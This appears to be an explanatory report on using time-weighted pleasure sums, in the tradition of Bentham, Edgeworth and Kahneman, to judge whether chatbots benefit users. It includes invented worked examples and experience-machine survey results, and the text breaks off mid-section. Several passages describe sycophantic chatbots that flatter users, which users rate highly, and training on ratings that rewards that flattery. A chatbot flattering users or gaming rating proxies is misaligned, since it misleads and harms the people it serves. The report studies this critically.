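# Time-Weighted Pleasure as a Criterion of User Benefit for AI Systems

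## What a time-weighted pleasure measure is

A time-weighted pleasure measure is a single number for how pleasant or unpleasant a stretch of someone's life was. It is a weighted sum of how good or bad the person felt at each moment, where the weight may depend on when the moment occurs. Jeremy Bentham and Francis Edgeworth had the idea long before anyone could collect the numbers, and *Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) gave it a modern form for scoring experiences such as medical procedures and holidays.

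People bring chatbots their quarrels, career decisions and bad evenings, and a company that builds one needs some way to tell whether its users are better off for having used it. One way is to add up users' pleasure. How good this measure is depends on what else "better off" might mean, and on whether the company distinguishes pleasure from several things that are much easier to count.

### One quarrel, four things to count

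In a hypothetical case, a man has fallen out with his brother over the sale of their mother's house. One evening he describes the quarrel to a chatbot, which tells him that his brother is greedy, that he has been patient for years, and that he doesn't owe anyone another phone call. He feels better than he has all week, gives the last reply a thumbs-up, and comes back the next evening and most evenings after that. Six months later, the brothers no longer speak, the man has lost two friends who saw his brother's point, and on an ordinary day he feels worse than he did before the first conversation.

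Parts of this story have real counterparts. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner et al., 2026) found that people who discussed personal matters for three weeks with a chatbot that affirmed their views felt better after the conversations than people with a neutral one, but were slightly less satisfied with their real-life social contact. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain et al., 2026) found that users gave a thumbs-up at an above-average rate to conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude that could distort their beliefs or choices. A post quoted in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes people who drift away from friends while ChatGPT keeps telling them they are right to. But three weeks is much shorter than the six months in the story, and the Claude data are single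 transcripts, so the example of the man and his brother only helps to separate ideas and isn't evidence about chatbots in general.

The company's logs record his *engagement*, which is observed use such as clicks, messages, session length and return visits. They also record a *satisfaction signal*, which is a user's rating of a response or session, here the thumbs-up. They do not record his *instant utility*, which is how good or bad an experience feels at one moment, or his *welfare*, or well-being, which is how well his life goes for him. His instant utility was high during the chats and low on many mornings afterwards. We stipulate that his welfare has fallen, and this should hold under most theories of welfare, because he feels worse, he has lost people who mattered to him, and we can suppose that he would not have chosen this with a clear head.

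These four measure different things. Engagement is based on people's choices, which can fail to reflect pleasure at all. Kahneman and his co-authors describe a patient with profound amnesia who has two toasters, one of which gives him an electric shock when he takes out the toast. He forgets the shock by the next morning, so he is indifferent between the toasters and keeps using both. A usage log would show that the two are equally popular. A chatbot user with a normal memory can remember bad experiences, but he may still come back out of habit or because the alternative is an empty flat.

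Ratings have a different weakness. A survey at the end of a session measures, at best, *remembered utility*, a person's later judgement of how good or bad a past episode felt. Kahneman and Riis point out in *Living, and thinking about it* that asking how an episode was is very different from asking how someone feels now, because it requires the person to retrieve past feelings accurately and combine them sensibly. Often a survey does not measure even remembered utility, since a user may well give a thumbs-up to a reply that was correct but unpleasant to read.

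The gap between instant utility and welfare is of a different kind, and it is easy to infer too much from it. Someone who thinks that pleasure and pain are all that matter in a life can readily agree that the man is worse off, because the evening chats were a small share of his six months. They need a way to put the good evenings and the bad mornings on one scale and add them up.

### The formula and its three forms

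The general form is

V = Σₜ w(t) · u(t)

where u(t) is instant utility at time t, w(t) is the weight on that time, and the sum runs over all the times in the period. The scale for u(t) has a zero at the point where the experience is neither pleasant nor unpleasant; values above it are pleasant and values below it unpleasant. The zero is important, because without it nobody could say whether an extra hour of a given experience should raise the sum or lower it.

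The made-up figures below illustrate the man's case. Each is his average instant utility over a month, on a scale from −5 to +5. The second row shows what his months would have been like with a chatbot that set out his brother's side as well as his own.

| | t = 0 | t = 1 | t = 2 | t = 3 | t = 4 | t = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot that takes his side | 3 | 3 | 1 | −1 | −2 | −2 |
| Chatbot that gives both sides | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

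With *equal weights*, w(t) = 1 for every month, and V is the sum: 2 for the agreeable chatbot and 4 for the even-handed one. This is *total utility*. With a continuous record instead of monthly figures, the sum would become an integral, ∫ u(t) dt, which is the area between the curve of instant utility and the neutral line, with area below the line counted as negative. Kahneman and his co-authors argue for this form. They conclude that the total depends only on how long a person spends at each level of pleasure or displeasure, not on the order, so rearranging the man's six months with the agreeable chatbot would leave V at 2.

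The second form is the *average per unit of time*. Here w(t) = 1/T, where T is the length of the period, and the two chatbots score about 0.33 and 0.67. *Objective happiness* (Kahneman, 1999) defines a person's objective happiness over a period in this way. The average and the total give the same ranking for periods of the same length, but can give different rankings when the lengths differ. A twenty-minute conversation at +2 has a higher average than an hour-long one at +1, but a lower total (40 against 60, counting in minutes). This matters because a chatbot can influence how long people stay. If a developer scored sessions by their total, every extra minute above neutral would improve the score, whereas an extra minute raises the average only if it is better than the average of the minutes before it.

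In the third form, the weights shrink over time according to w(t) = δᵗ, where δ is a *discount factor* between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.9 per month, the first month counts in full, the second at 0.9, and the third at 0.81. The agreeable chatbot now scores about 3.29 and the even-handed one about 2.79, which reverses their ranking even though the man's experience is the same. The report later discusses how much the size of δ matters and whether anyone should discount pleasure at all.

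These three are not the only options. Some philosophers hold that a life that starts badly and improves is better than one that starts well and gets worse, even if the total is the same. Weights that rise over time could express that view, at least roughly.

Two further choices that can change the answer do not appear in the formula. The first is which moments to include in the sum. If t covers only the minutes the man spends in the app, the agreeable chatbot probably wins under all three forms, because he keeps enjoying the chats and his bad hours fall outside them. But the theory allows a longer period. Kahneman and his co-authors give the example of an outcome that includes both a safari in Kenya and the later occasions of showing slides and telling stories about it. For a chatbot, the equivalent would be the rest of the user's life, or as much of it as the conversations affect.

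The other choice is what to compare the total with. A system's benefit to a user is V with the system minus V with whatever he would have had instead. The man's six months with the agreeable chatbot were pleasant on balance, since they total 2, but compared with the even-handed chatbot the difference is −2. Compared with six months without a chatbot, the difference could be anything. The measure is hard to use in large part because only one of the two lives being compared ever takes place.

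### Criterion, proxy and target

People who propose judging AI systems by pleasure may mean any of three things, and an argument against one often does not refute the others.

The most ambitious proposal is that V is the *criterion* of benefit, meaning that it is what makes something a benefit, not just a sign of one. On this proposal, the even-handed chatbot is better for the man because it gives him a higher V, and there is no further fact about his good that V could fail to measure. The mathematics cannot establish this. Kahneman and colleagues say explicitly that their analysis applies only where "a separate value judgment designates experienced utility as a relevant criterion", and they deny endorsing Bentham's view that pleasure and pain should govern everything we do.

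A more modest proposal treats V as a *proxy* for welfare, which we cannot observe directly or soon enough. But no company has a running record of its users' pleasure either, so in practice ratings or usage stand in for V, and V stands in for welfare. (Someone who takes V to be the criterion needs only the first proxy.) Either proxy can be weaker than it looks. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) warns that poor proxies may steer users away from a flourishing life. It cites a study in which current illness accounted for only 20% of the variation in people's reported well-being, even though one might expect health to be a very good guide to well-being towards the end of life.

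Finally, V could be a *target*, the quantity that developers train a system to raise. They already train systems to raise cruder quantities. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way to train chatbots, people rate or compare responses, and developers train the model to give responses that would score well. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, object that this assumes that what users prefer in the moment is a reliable guide to what benefits them and society over time. They also recall that recommender systems, which pick videos or posts for a feed, went through a similar stage. Platforms saw that clicks were a poor guide to users' longer-term interests and moved to longer-term measures, but these were mostly retention and continued use, which still measure engagement over a longer period.

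V can succeed at one of these jobs and fail at another. If pleasure is all that matters, V is the correct criterion, but it might be useless as a proxy because nobody can record six months of a man's feelings, let alone the feelings he would have had if those months had gone differently. If friendship is good for people apart from how it feels, V is the wrong criterion. But people who lose friends tend to feel worse, so a fall in the man's V around the fourth month could still be a useful warning that something had gone wrong.

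A proxy can also work well until someone trains on it. If a chatbot has not been tuned for ratings, a high rating may be decent evidence of a helpful answer. But flattery also raises ratings, so once the chatbot is trained to get high ratings, more of them will come from flattery and they will be weaker evidence of helpfulness. Gabriel and colleagues raise a similar concern, warning that developers could mistake manipulative behaviour for behaviour that contributes to the user's well-being. Using V itself as the target would not remove the problem, because training always relies on an estimate of V and can exploit any errors in that estimate.

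### What welfare might consist in

Whether V could be the criterion depends on what welfare is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry describes the three standard kinds of theory. Hedonism holds that only pleasure and pain make a life go well or badly for the person living it, so a chatbot benefits its user exactly to the extent that it improves the balance of pleasure over pain across the user's life. Desire theories hold that a person's life goes well to the extent that what they want comes about. Some versions count only *reflective preferences*, meaning what a person would want for themselves if they were informed and thinking calmly. Objective list theories hold that some things, such as knowledge and friendship, benefit a person whether or not they enjoy or want them. The list may also include autonomy and pleasure.

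The rest of this report first covers the criterion itself: why anyone would equate a user's benefit with total pleasure, whether some pleasures are no benefit at all, and the case for reflective preferences, or for autonomy, skill, relationships and knowledge, as the better answer. It then covers whether anyone can measure u(t) and add it up across moments, and whether w(t) should shrink as t grows. The next topic is whether signals available within minutes or days can estimate welfare months later, and what experiments with chatbot users have found about this. The report ends with what happens when developers train a system to raise the measure, and a judgement on which of the three jobs, if any, the measure can do.

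## The case for total pleasure over time

Hedonism about welfare sounds worse than it is, because in everyday speech a hedonist is someone who pursues immediate pleasure and suffers for it later. Gregory (2015), in *Hedonism*, points out that a philosophical hedonist can approve of someone who works long, miserable hours to afford an early retirement of peaceful contemplation. If the retirement is pleasant and long enough, the miserable years were good for them on balance.

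Historical hedonists, including Epicurus, Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill, mostly argued that pleasure is the only good because it is the only thing anyone ultimately wants. According to Heathwood's overview, *Hedonism*, almost everyone now rejects this argument, including hedonists, who rely on other arguments. People want things other than pleasure for their own sake, such as their children's happiness or a win for their team. The argument also assumes that only what a person wants for its own sake is good for them. This is a desire theory of welfare, which competes with hedonism.

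### Why pleasure might be all that matters

The simplest argument is that hedonism gets ordinary cases right and explains them. Torture, headaches and depression are bad for people, parties and good food are good for them, and the obvious explanation in each case is how they feel. Gregory adds that it is very hard to think of a time when your life was going badly but you felt great. The man who fell out with his brother felt great only on some evenings. Depression, like nausea or an itch you can't reach, is unpleasant without exactly being painful, so hedonists should count everything unpleasant as bad, not only pain.

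Hedonism also explains which things have welfare. Cars, numbers and solar systems have no experiences, and they have no welfare. People who are unsure whether lobsters have welfare are usually unsure whether lobsters are conscious. This supports hedonism but isn't enough to establish it. Someone who thinks that friendship is good for us in itself can agree that only conscious beings have welfare, because only conscious beings can have friends.

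Many people are drawn to hedonism by the *experience requirement*, the idea that nothing can affect your welfare without affecting your experience. Gregory asks us to imagine a brother who has moved to Australia and can't be contacted. In one day he enjoys a party, breaks his arm, learns that he is dying of cancer, and then learns that it is treatable. If his fortunes were part of our welfare, our lives would have got better and worse all day without our noticing, which is hard to believe. Gregory is cautious about the argument, though, because the requirement is so close to hedonism that an opponent has little reason to grant it. The requirement can also seem more obvious than it is, because "good for you" can mean either "adds to your welfare" or "good from your point of view".

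Heathwood gives an argument that may do more to persuade someone who isn't already a hedonist. He asks us to imagine a person who has the usual alternatives to pleasure, such as knowledge, friendship and achievement, but enjoys none of them. The more vividly we imagine this person's indifference, the less these things seem like benefits. The underlying principle is that a benefit has to appeal to the person who receives it. For hedonism itself to meet this condition, pleasure can't just be a particular sensation, since someone could be indifferent to that sensation too. Hedonists do better if they say that an experience is pleasant when the person having it likes it for how it feels. Even then, the argument shows at most that a good must be enjoyed to benefit someone. Knowledge you enjoy could still be better for you than an equally enjoyable false belief.

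Finally, hedonism offers a way to compare very different goods. Suppose a developer has to choose between making a chatbot a better teacher and making it better company for lonely people. With only a list of separate goods, the developer can't tell how much skill is worth how much company. A hedonist would compare how much pleasure each adds to people's lives. In *The Hedonical Calculus* (1879), Edgeworth assumed as an axiom that all pleasures are commensurable, whatever their kind and whoever feels them. Yee (2024), in *Edgeworth's mathematization of social well-being*, finds that Edgeworth had already assumed in an 1877 book that very different pleasures can be compared, and had supported this only with examples. The philosopher Henry Sidgwick objected at the time that experience could not verify it. If moments of pleasure can be added at all, which a later section examines, hedonists have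 a common scale that their rivals would have to find somewhere else.

### Bentham's dimensions

Bentham's *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789) gives the fullest early account of what to add up. Bentham wanted lawmakers to know the value of the pleasures and pains their laws would cause. He listed six dimensions of this value for a single person, which correspond to parts of the formula V = Σₜ w(t) · u(t) as follows.

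| Dimension | What it means | Where it belongs in the sum |
|---|---|---|
| Intensity | how strong the pleasure is | the size of u(t) |
| Duration | how long it lasts | how many moments have that u(t) |
| Certainty | how likely it is to happen | a probability, when someone is forecasting u(t) |
| Propinquity | how soon it will happen | the weight w(t), if it belongs anywhere |
| Fecundity | the chance that more of the same kind will follow | u(t) at later times |
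| Purity | the chance that the opposite kind will not follow | u(t) at later times |

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism* points out that only intensity and duration make a pleasure more valuable in itself. Certainty matters because we have to choose before we know what will happen. A later section discusses whether propinquity should matter, so that a pleasure counts for less because it is further away.

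Fecundity and purity are the important ones for judging a chatbot. Bentham says that, strictly, they are properties of the act that produced the pleasure, not of the pleasure itself. The man's evenings with the agreeable chatbot were impure because the same conversations also led to bad mornings, but this did not make the evenings less pleasant. Someone who already has a complete record of u(t) should therefore not make a further deduction for impurity, because the record already includes the bad mornings and the deduction would count them twice.

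To work out an act's tendency for one person, Bentham adds up the pleasures and pains it produces at first and those it produces afterwards. The tendency is good if the pleasures outweigh the pains. He then repeats this for everyone else affected, which adds a seventh dimension, extent, that we don't need when asking about one user. So a hedonist who judged a chatbot only by how its users felt while using it would leave out the later pleasures and pains, which are half of the effects Bentham lists.

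### Edgeworth's integral

Bentham doesn't say when "afterwards" ends. Edgeworth, in *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), does. He imagines a perfect instrument, the hedonimeter, that continuously records how much pleasure a person is feeling. The smallest increase in pleasure that the person can notice serves as its unit of intensity. As in the previous section, the person's happiness between two times is the area between the curve and the neutral line. But if the question is what would be best for the person from now on, Edgeworth says that the area has to run from the present into the "infinitely future time". For one person with equal weights, this gives

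H = ∫₀^∞ u(t) dt

A dead person feels nothing, so the curve is zero after death and H is the total for the rest of the person's life. The infinite upper limit is still useful because it stops anyone from ending the sum at a convenient point, such as the end of a session or a financial quarter.

Edgeworth treated this integral as a step towards a sum over all sentient beings. Baccini (2025), in *Edgeworth's exact and naturally weighted evolutionary utilitarianism*, shows that Edgeworth gave beings different weights according to their supposed capacity for pleasure, and used this to justify ranking human races, sexes and classes as well as species. The integral for one person needs no such weights because it includes only that person's pleasure.

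### Benefit as a difference between two lives

A system's benefit to its user is, as before, the difference between two such totals. With u₁(t) for the life with the system and u₀(t) for the life the same person would have had without it, this is

B = ∫₀^∞ u₁(t) dt − ∫₀^∞ u₀(t) dt

B can be split into the difference during use and the difference at all other times. Judging a system by how users feel while using it leaves out the second part, and hedonism gives no reason to leave it out. If pleasure is what makes a life go well, a pleasant hour at breakfast is worth as much as an equally pleasant hour in an app.

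They also get the first part wrong. If a user spends an hour at +2 with a chatbot when he would otherwise have spent it at +3 with a friend, he is a point worse off during the session itself. However closely the company studied his mood, it would record a pleasant hour, because he never experienced the hour with his friend.

Bentham's procedure comes close to this definition, because it counts only the pleasures and pains that an act produces. He also says that averting a pain is equivalent to producing a pleasure. By the same reasoning, preventing a pleasure, such as a dinner with friends, should count as producing a pain. Subtracting one whole life from the other accounts for such losses without our having to list them. Moments that are the same in both lives cancel out, so we only need to know where the lives differ and by how much, not how good the user's life is overall. The definition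 also covers changes in the length of a life. If a chatbot persuades someone to have a mole checked in time, u₀(t) may drop to zero decades before u₁(t) does, and all the good and bad moments of those extra decades count towards B.

As the example of the man's two chatbots showed, the result depends on what we compare the system with. We might compare a reply with a different reply, a session with an evening without the system, or a product with a world where it was never built. Anyone who reports a benefit should say which comparison they used.

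### A pleasant evening that does harm

The following figures are invented to show how the sum works. The scale again runs from −5 to +5, and one unit is one hour at +1.

At eleven in the evening, a woman opens a companion chatbot. Without it, she would read for half an hour at +1 and then sleep, which we count as zero. Her pleasure from chatting is +3 in the first hour, +2 in the second and +1 in the third, when she continues mainly out of inertia. After a full night's sleep, her 16 waking hours the next day would have averaged +1. Losing sleep makes her tired and short-tempered, so that average falls to +0.95 if she stops at midnight, +0.8 if she stops at one and +0.5 if she stops at two.

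| She stops at | Pleasure with the chatbot | Lost reading | Lost the next day | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| midnight | 3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| 1 a.m. | 5 | 0.5 | 3.2 | 1.3 |
| 2 a.m. | 6 | 0.5 | 8 | −2.5 |

Her pleasure with the chatbot rises with every hour she stays, but she benefits most if she stops at midnight. A developer who counted only the pleasure within sessions would therefore prefer the one evening of the three that makes her worse off.

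The result is also sensitive to small changes in her mood. Three hours with the chatbot gain her 5.5 units more than reading would. A fall of about 0.34 in her average mood over 16 waking hours would cancel that gain. She could easily miss a drop of a third of a point on a ten-point scale, or blame it on work.

The same calculation can also come out in the chatbot's favour. If she could sleep late the next morning without harming her mood or anything else, the three hours would count for the full 5.5, and a hedonist would have to say that the evening was good for her, even if she was unable to stop. Some people will feel that the compulsion itself is bad for her, but a hedonist can agree only if it makes some part of her life less pleasant.

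### Unpleasant sessions that help

A student with an exam in two weeks spends ten hours practising with a tutoring chatbot that asks for his next step and points out his mistakes instead of giving him the answers. He finds this frustrating and averages −1 unit of pleasure per hour, whereas he would have averaged +1 with a chatbot that solved the problems for him. During those ten hours, he therefore gets 20 fewer units of pleasure from the tutor than he would have from the other chatbot.

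If the student fails, he must spend 30 hours of his summer revising at −1 instead of enjoying free time at +1, which lowers his total pleasure by 60 units. Suppose his chance of failing is 50% with the chatbot that gives answers and 10% with the tutor. The tutor then prevents an average loss of 0.4 × 60 = 24 units, so its expected benefit is 24 − 20 = 4 units. Weighting the loss by its probability accounts for what Bentham called certainty. The benefit is larger if the student also enjoys next year's course more because he understands the material, an effect Bentham called fecundity.

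Someone choosing a tutor can act on the expected benefit, but the actual benefit will differ from it. If the student would have failed without the tutor and passes with it, he gains 40. If he would have passed anyway, he loses 20. Hedonists have long had to distinguish actual from predicted results, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same division among hedonistic theories of right action. When B is the criterion, the benefit is the actual difference.

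The same reasoning applies to unwelcome criticism. A best man shows a chatbot his wedding speech and learns that his joke about the groom's former girlfriend will embarrass the bride. He is annoyed for ten minutes at −2, when praise would have put him at +2, so the criticism lowers his total by about 0.7 units. If the joke would have lowered his pleasure from +2 to −1 for four hours of the reception, the criticism also prevents a loss of 12 units, leaving him more than 11 units better off. But if his sister would have read the speech the next morning and told him the same thing, he would have been annoyed and cut the joke anyway, so the benefit of an identical conversation with the chatbot would be close to zero.

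### Good in itself and good for what it brings

A hedonist can describe all these cases by distinguishing *intrinsic* value, which a thing has in itself, from *instrumental* value, which it has because of what it leads to or prevents. Heathwood's example is medicine, which is good for us only because of what it brings, such as health. A hedonist would add that health is good for us only because of the pleasure it makes possible and the suffering it prevents.

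The woman's three hours with the chatbot were intrinsically good for her because they were pleasant, but they were also instrumentally bad, and the harm outweighed the pleasure. The student's ten hours with the tutor were intrinsically bad but instrumentally good. A hedonist can therefore accept that compulsive use can be pleasant and a good lesson unpleasant. Critics who object that hedonism must favour the flattering chatbot over the strict tutor confuse the value of the session with the value of everything that follows from it.

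Hedonists say something similar about friendship, knowledge and skill. They agree that the man who quarrelled with his brother was worse off for losing his friends, but they explain this by the pleasure he would have had from their company and support. Heathwood also reports the suggestion that people mistake very reliable means to pleasure for things that are good in themselves. If learning something nearly always leads to pleasure sooner or later, we may come to think of knowledge as good even when it pleases nobody.

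This reply works for the late night because the next day is worse. If a case seems bad for the person even though they feel no worse later, the hedonist needs a different answer. The experience machine, which the next section discusses, is the best-known case of that kind.

### The paradox of hedonism

Another objection is that aiming at pleasure is a poor way to get it. Mill thought that people are happy only when their minds are on something other than their own happiness, and Sidgwick called this problem the paradox of hedonism. A chatbot user who keeps stopping to ask himself whether he is enjoying the conversation will probably enjoy it less, and a chatbot that kept asking him would make things worse.

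Hedonism about welfare is a claim about what makes a life good for someone, and Heathwood notes that it includes no practical advice on how to get such a life. The problem above would be serious if hedonism required people to pursue pleasure at every moment, but it doesn't. If people enjoy their lives more when they care about their children, their work or their garden for its own sake, a hedonist should hope they live that way. Bentham did not expect anyone to go through his calculation before every decision.

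Edgeworth, defending the more general aim of happiness for everyone, compares this to an exam. A student with an hour to prove a theorem does better to think about other theorems that might serve as premises than to keep the conclusion constantly in mind, but the hour is still a success only if the student reaches that conclusion. Similarly, a company could accept B as the criterion of benefit and still build a chatbot designed to answer people's tax questions correctly, without taking their pleasure into account.

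Even with this reply, the company still needs a reason to believe that accurate tax answers add more to its users' total pleasure than flattery does, and that reason has to come from someone's estimate of B. The paradox shows that the user need not make this estimate during a conversation, and perhaps that the chatbot should not either.

### The cost of the answer

Hedonists who count the whole life avoid the charge that they would approve of anything that feels good at the time. But this makes a benefit very hard to see, even for the person who receives it. The woman knows how tired she is the next day, but she never experiences the better day she would have had. Suppose a man spends a pleasant evening with a chatbot and so misses a party where he would have met someone he'd have been happy with for forty years. He has suffered an enormous loss under the definition of B, though he will never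 know about it.

This is in tension with the story of the brother in Australia, which was meant to persuade us that nothing can make our lives better or worse without our noticing. Hedonists can still insist that every harm consists in a difference between two courses of experience, but they can't guarantee that anyone will experience that difference.

Suppose ten students like this one have the same tutor and the same frustrating ten hours, and the tutor never causes anyone to fail. On average, nine pass and one fails despite the tutor. Four of the nine would have failed without it and are 40 units better off. The other five would have passed anyway, and they and the student who failed are each 20 units worse off. The average benefit is +4, as before. A company offering this tutor could learn this average by giving some students a different tutor and comparing the groups over the following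 months. It could not learn from any student's session, even with a perfect hedonimeter, whether that student was one of the four.

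## Pleasures that seem to be no benefit

A hedonist can easily explain why a pleasant evening was bad for someone who felt terrible the next day. It is harder to explain a case in which someone's total pleasure is high, counting every later effect on it, and the person still seems no better off. Philosophers have described several such cases, and in each they argue that hedonism implies a certain claim about the case, that the claim is false, and that hedonism is therefore false. This argument is valid, so a hedonist has to reject one of its premises.

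### Five cases

In *The Experience Machine*, a passage from his 1974 book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Robert Nozick imagines a machine that can give you any experience you like. While you float in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain, you seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend. You don't know that you are in the tank, and everyone else can plug in too, so nobody needs you to stay outside. Nozick thought we should refuse to plug in, because we care about what we are and not only about how our time is filled. He says there is no answer to whether someone who has been in the tank for years is brave or kind.

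Shelly Kagan's case of the deceived businessman could happen without new technology. In the version retold in Buscicchi's *The Nature, Value and Paradoxes of Pleasure* (2021), the man died content, believing that his family loved him, his town respected him and his firm was doing well. In fact, his wife was unfaithful, his children were nice to him so that they could borrow the car, his neighbours wanted his donations, and his partner was stealing from the firm. He never found out, so his life contained as much pleasure as it would have if his beliefs had been true.

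Other critics object to particular pleasures. Fred Feldman, whose own version of hedonism comes up below, discusses a terrorist who enjoys the suffering of children.

Roger Crisp raises a problem about quantity by imagining a soul waiting to be born, which can have either the life of the composer Joseph Haydn or the life of an oyster. Haydn's life is successful, cheerful and 77 years long. The oyster has only a very mild pleasure, like "floating very drunk in a warm bath", but it can live as long as the soul likes. If Haydn's years average +3 and the oyster's are always +0.01, counting one year at +1 as one unit, Haydn's total is 231 and the oyster overtakes him after 23,100 years. Ranking lives by their average would favour Haydn, but it would also rank a life of 30 years at +3 above a life with the same 30 years followed by 50 more at +2. The problem also comes up on a smaller scale in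 ordinary lives. With equal weights, 300 hours of idle chat at +0.1 are worth more to a user than ten hours at +2.5 spent learning to play a song.

The last case comes from the economist Amartya Sen, who argued in the 1980s that people who have had very little for a long time may learn to enjoy small mercies and stop wanting what they can't have. His examples include landless labourers and wives dominated by their husbands. Such people may be cheerful, and a measure of their pleasure would then give little sign that anything is wrong.

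The table gives the two premises for each case. The conclusion is always that hedonism is false.

| Case | If hedonism is true, then | But it seems that |
|---|---|---|
| Experience machine | a life in the machine is better for you than a less pleasant real life | it would be worse for you |
| Deceived businessman | his life was as good for him as it would have been if his beliefs had been true | the life with true beliefs would have been better for him |
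| Malicious pleasure | the terrorist benefits from his enjoyment | the enjoyment does him no good |
| Haydn and the oyster | a long enough oyster life is better to have than Haydn's | Haydn's is better, however long the oyster lives |
| Contentment with very little | a dominated wife is doing as well as an equally cheerful woman who is free | she is doing worse |

### A user who believes that a chatbot cares

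A retired teacher who lives alone talks to a companion chatbot for an hour every evening. It asks about her knee and tells her that it has been thinking about her. Her pleasure averages +3 over the hour, mainly because she believes that the chatbot cares about her. Suppose that this chatbot doesn't, whether or not one ever could. Suppose also that she never finds out and that the chats don't keep her from seeing anyone. The time-weighted pleasure measure gives her 3 units for the evening, just as it would for an equally pleasant hour with a friend who did care.

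Her neighbour uses the same chatbot and enjoys it just as much, but thinks of it as a character in a good radio serial. The chatbot is neither woman's friend, but only the teacher believes it is hers. If we think the neighbour is better off, we are counting the teacher's false belief against her. If we think both women are missing something a real friend would give them, we are counting friendship as a benefit in itself. A hedonist can't count either, since the pleasure is the same.

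None of this shows that the chatbot is bad for the teacher. Without it, she might have spent the hour watching television at +0.5. Gregory argues that false pleasures still have some value, since having them is better than having no pleasure at all. A critic can therefore agree that the teacher benefits from the chatbot and claim only that she gains less than the 2.5 units a hedonist would count.

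Hedonists might doubt that the teacher will never find out. The company could withdraw the product, or an update could change its manner so much that she realizes her mistake, and pleasure that depends on a mistake is less secure than pleasure that doesn't. This is a good reason to worry about real users, but it doesn't remove the problem. Gregory changes the businessman into an astronaut on a one-way mission, already out of contact with everyone he is wrong about, and the astronaut's life still seems to lack something. We can likewise suppose that the teacher dies before the company changes anything.

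### Can we trust our reactions?

Many hedonists reply that our reactions to these cases are unreliable. People may refuse the experience machine because they worry it will break down, because they feel they would be abandoning their children, or because of *status quo bias*, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. Philosophers have tested this reply with surveys, mostly about the machine.

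In 2010, Felipe De Brigard reversed the question. He asked students to imagine learning that they had been in an experience machine all along, by mistake, and could either stay or go back to their real lives. In one version their real life was in a maximum security prison, and in another they were a multimillionaire artist in Monaco. Each version had 24 respondents.

Weijers (2013) argues in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* that status quo bias affects the reversed cases too. He gave some students Nozick's original case and others a story about a stranger called Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality. Nearly all of Boris's best experiences happened in the machine. The students who read about Boris had to say which life would be best for him from now on, ignoring the effects on anyone else.

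*Nozick's experience machine* (Hindriks and Douven, 2018) compared an experience machine to a daily pill that makes nearly all your experiences pleasant but leaves you in the real world. *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers, 2018), a set of workshop slides, tested how much relationships matter. Weijers asked 140 Americans whether they should enter a machine, and asked another 101 the same question after telling them that all their friends and family had already entered machines of their own.

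In *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, Rowland (2017) changed the story so that Boris would be equally happy in either life, and gave it to 81 people online.

| Study | Choice | Chose the machine or pill |
|---|---|---|
| De Brigard | stay in the machine, or go to prison | 87% |
| De Brigard | stay in the machine, or be rich in Monaco | 50% |
| Weijers | Nozick's original case | 16% |
| Weijers | Boris, much happier in the machine | 55% |
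| Hindriks and Douven | a machine | 29% |
| Hindriks and Douven | a pill | 53% |
| Weijers | a machine | 42% |
| Weijers | a machine, with friends and family in their own | 68% |
| Rowland | Boris, equally happy in either life | 10% |

The answers clearly depend on much more than how people value reality. The Monaco result is the most striking, because half of the students chose to stay in the machine even though the real life they were offered sounds very pleasant. Status quo bias could explain this, but so could the thought of losing everyone they knew. The comparison with Nozick's case is rough, since De Brigard never gave that case to his own students.

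Weijers's slides break down the gap of about 40 percentage points between Nozick's case and Boris's. About 16 points came from removing irrelevant worries, 12 from choosing for a stranger instead of oneself, and 12 from dividing Boris's past equally between the machine and reality. Choosing for a stranger should also weaken status quo bias, so that bias might account for up to 24 points.

Some people don't accept the thought experiment as described. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, 34% of those who chose reality in Weijers's test of Nozick's case gave reasons that contradicted the scenario, such as a fear that the machine would fail. Philosophers did no better in a 2018 study by Guido Löhr, where 46% of the philosophers who chose reality, and 39% of the laypeople, rejected part of the scenario or added to it. But it isn't always clear what counts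 as a mistake. Weijers counted people who called the machine scary or unnatural as having imagined too much, yet its artificiality was one of Nozick's own reasons for refusing to use it.

These results make it hard to argue against hedonism just by pointing out that most people would refuse the machine. But they don't show that most people are hedonists. As Rowland argues, someone can think that reality is good for us in itself but that a large gain in pleasure is worth more. Such a person would send Boris into the machine in Weijers's story, because he would be much happier there. To find out whether people value anything besides pleasure, we need to compare lives with equal pleasure. When Rowland did this, 73 of the 81 respondents chose the real life. The survey had no box for "it makes no difference", the answer a hedonist should give, but only one of the 73 said they would have ticked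 it.

Buscicchi, who defends hedonism, objects that Boris is equally happy in both lives, so he loses no happiness by choosing the real one. Even someone who is 95% sure that only pleasure matters should choose it, just as you should accept a free lottery ticket even if you doubt that it will win. This is a good objection to drawing conclusions from what people choose, but most of Rowland's respondents also explained their choice by saying that reality matters in itself. The philosopher Eden Lin instead describes two people with identical experiences, one in the world and one in a machine from birth, and asks whose life is better. Buscicchi thinks his objection applies here too, but it is weaker, because someone who is nearly sure that only pleasure matters should say that the two lives are probably equally good.

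De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, still argues that status quo bias and risk aversion may explain why people refuse the machine. Neither gives an obvious reason to prefer Boris's real life when he has no status quo to keep, the machine can't fail, and he will be equally happy either way. The deceived businessman case also compares equally pleasant lives, so the experiments do little to weaken the argument based on it. They may be more useful for understanding what the teacher is missing. In Weijers's slides, the share who would enter the machine rose from 42% to 68% when friends and family had entered machines of their own, which suggests that much of what people value in reality is the other people in it. However, the slides are not a published paper, and different people answered the two versions.

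### Reality and friendship as means to pleasure

Hedonists can also repeat their earlier reply, that we mistake reliable means to pleasure for things that are good in themselves. People who deceive us generally hurt us sooner or later, so out of habit we may treat deception as harmful even in a story where it does no harm.

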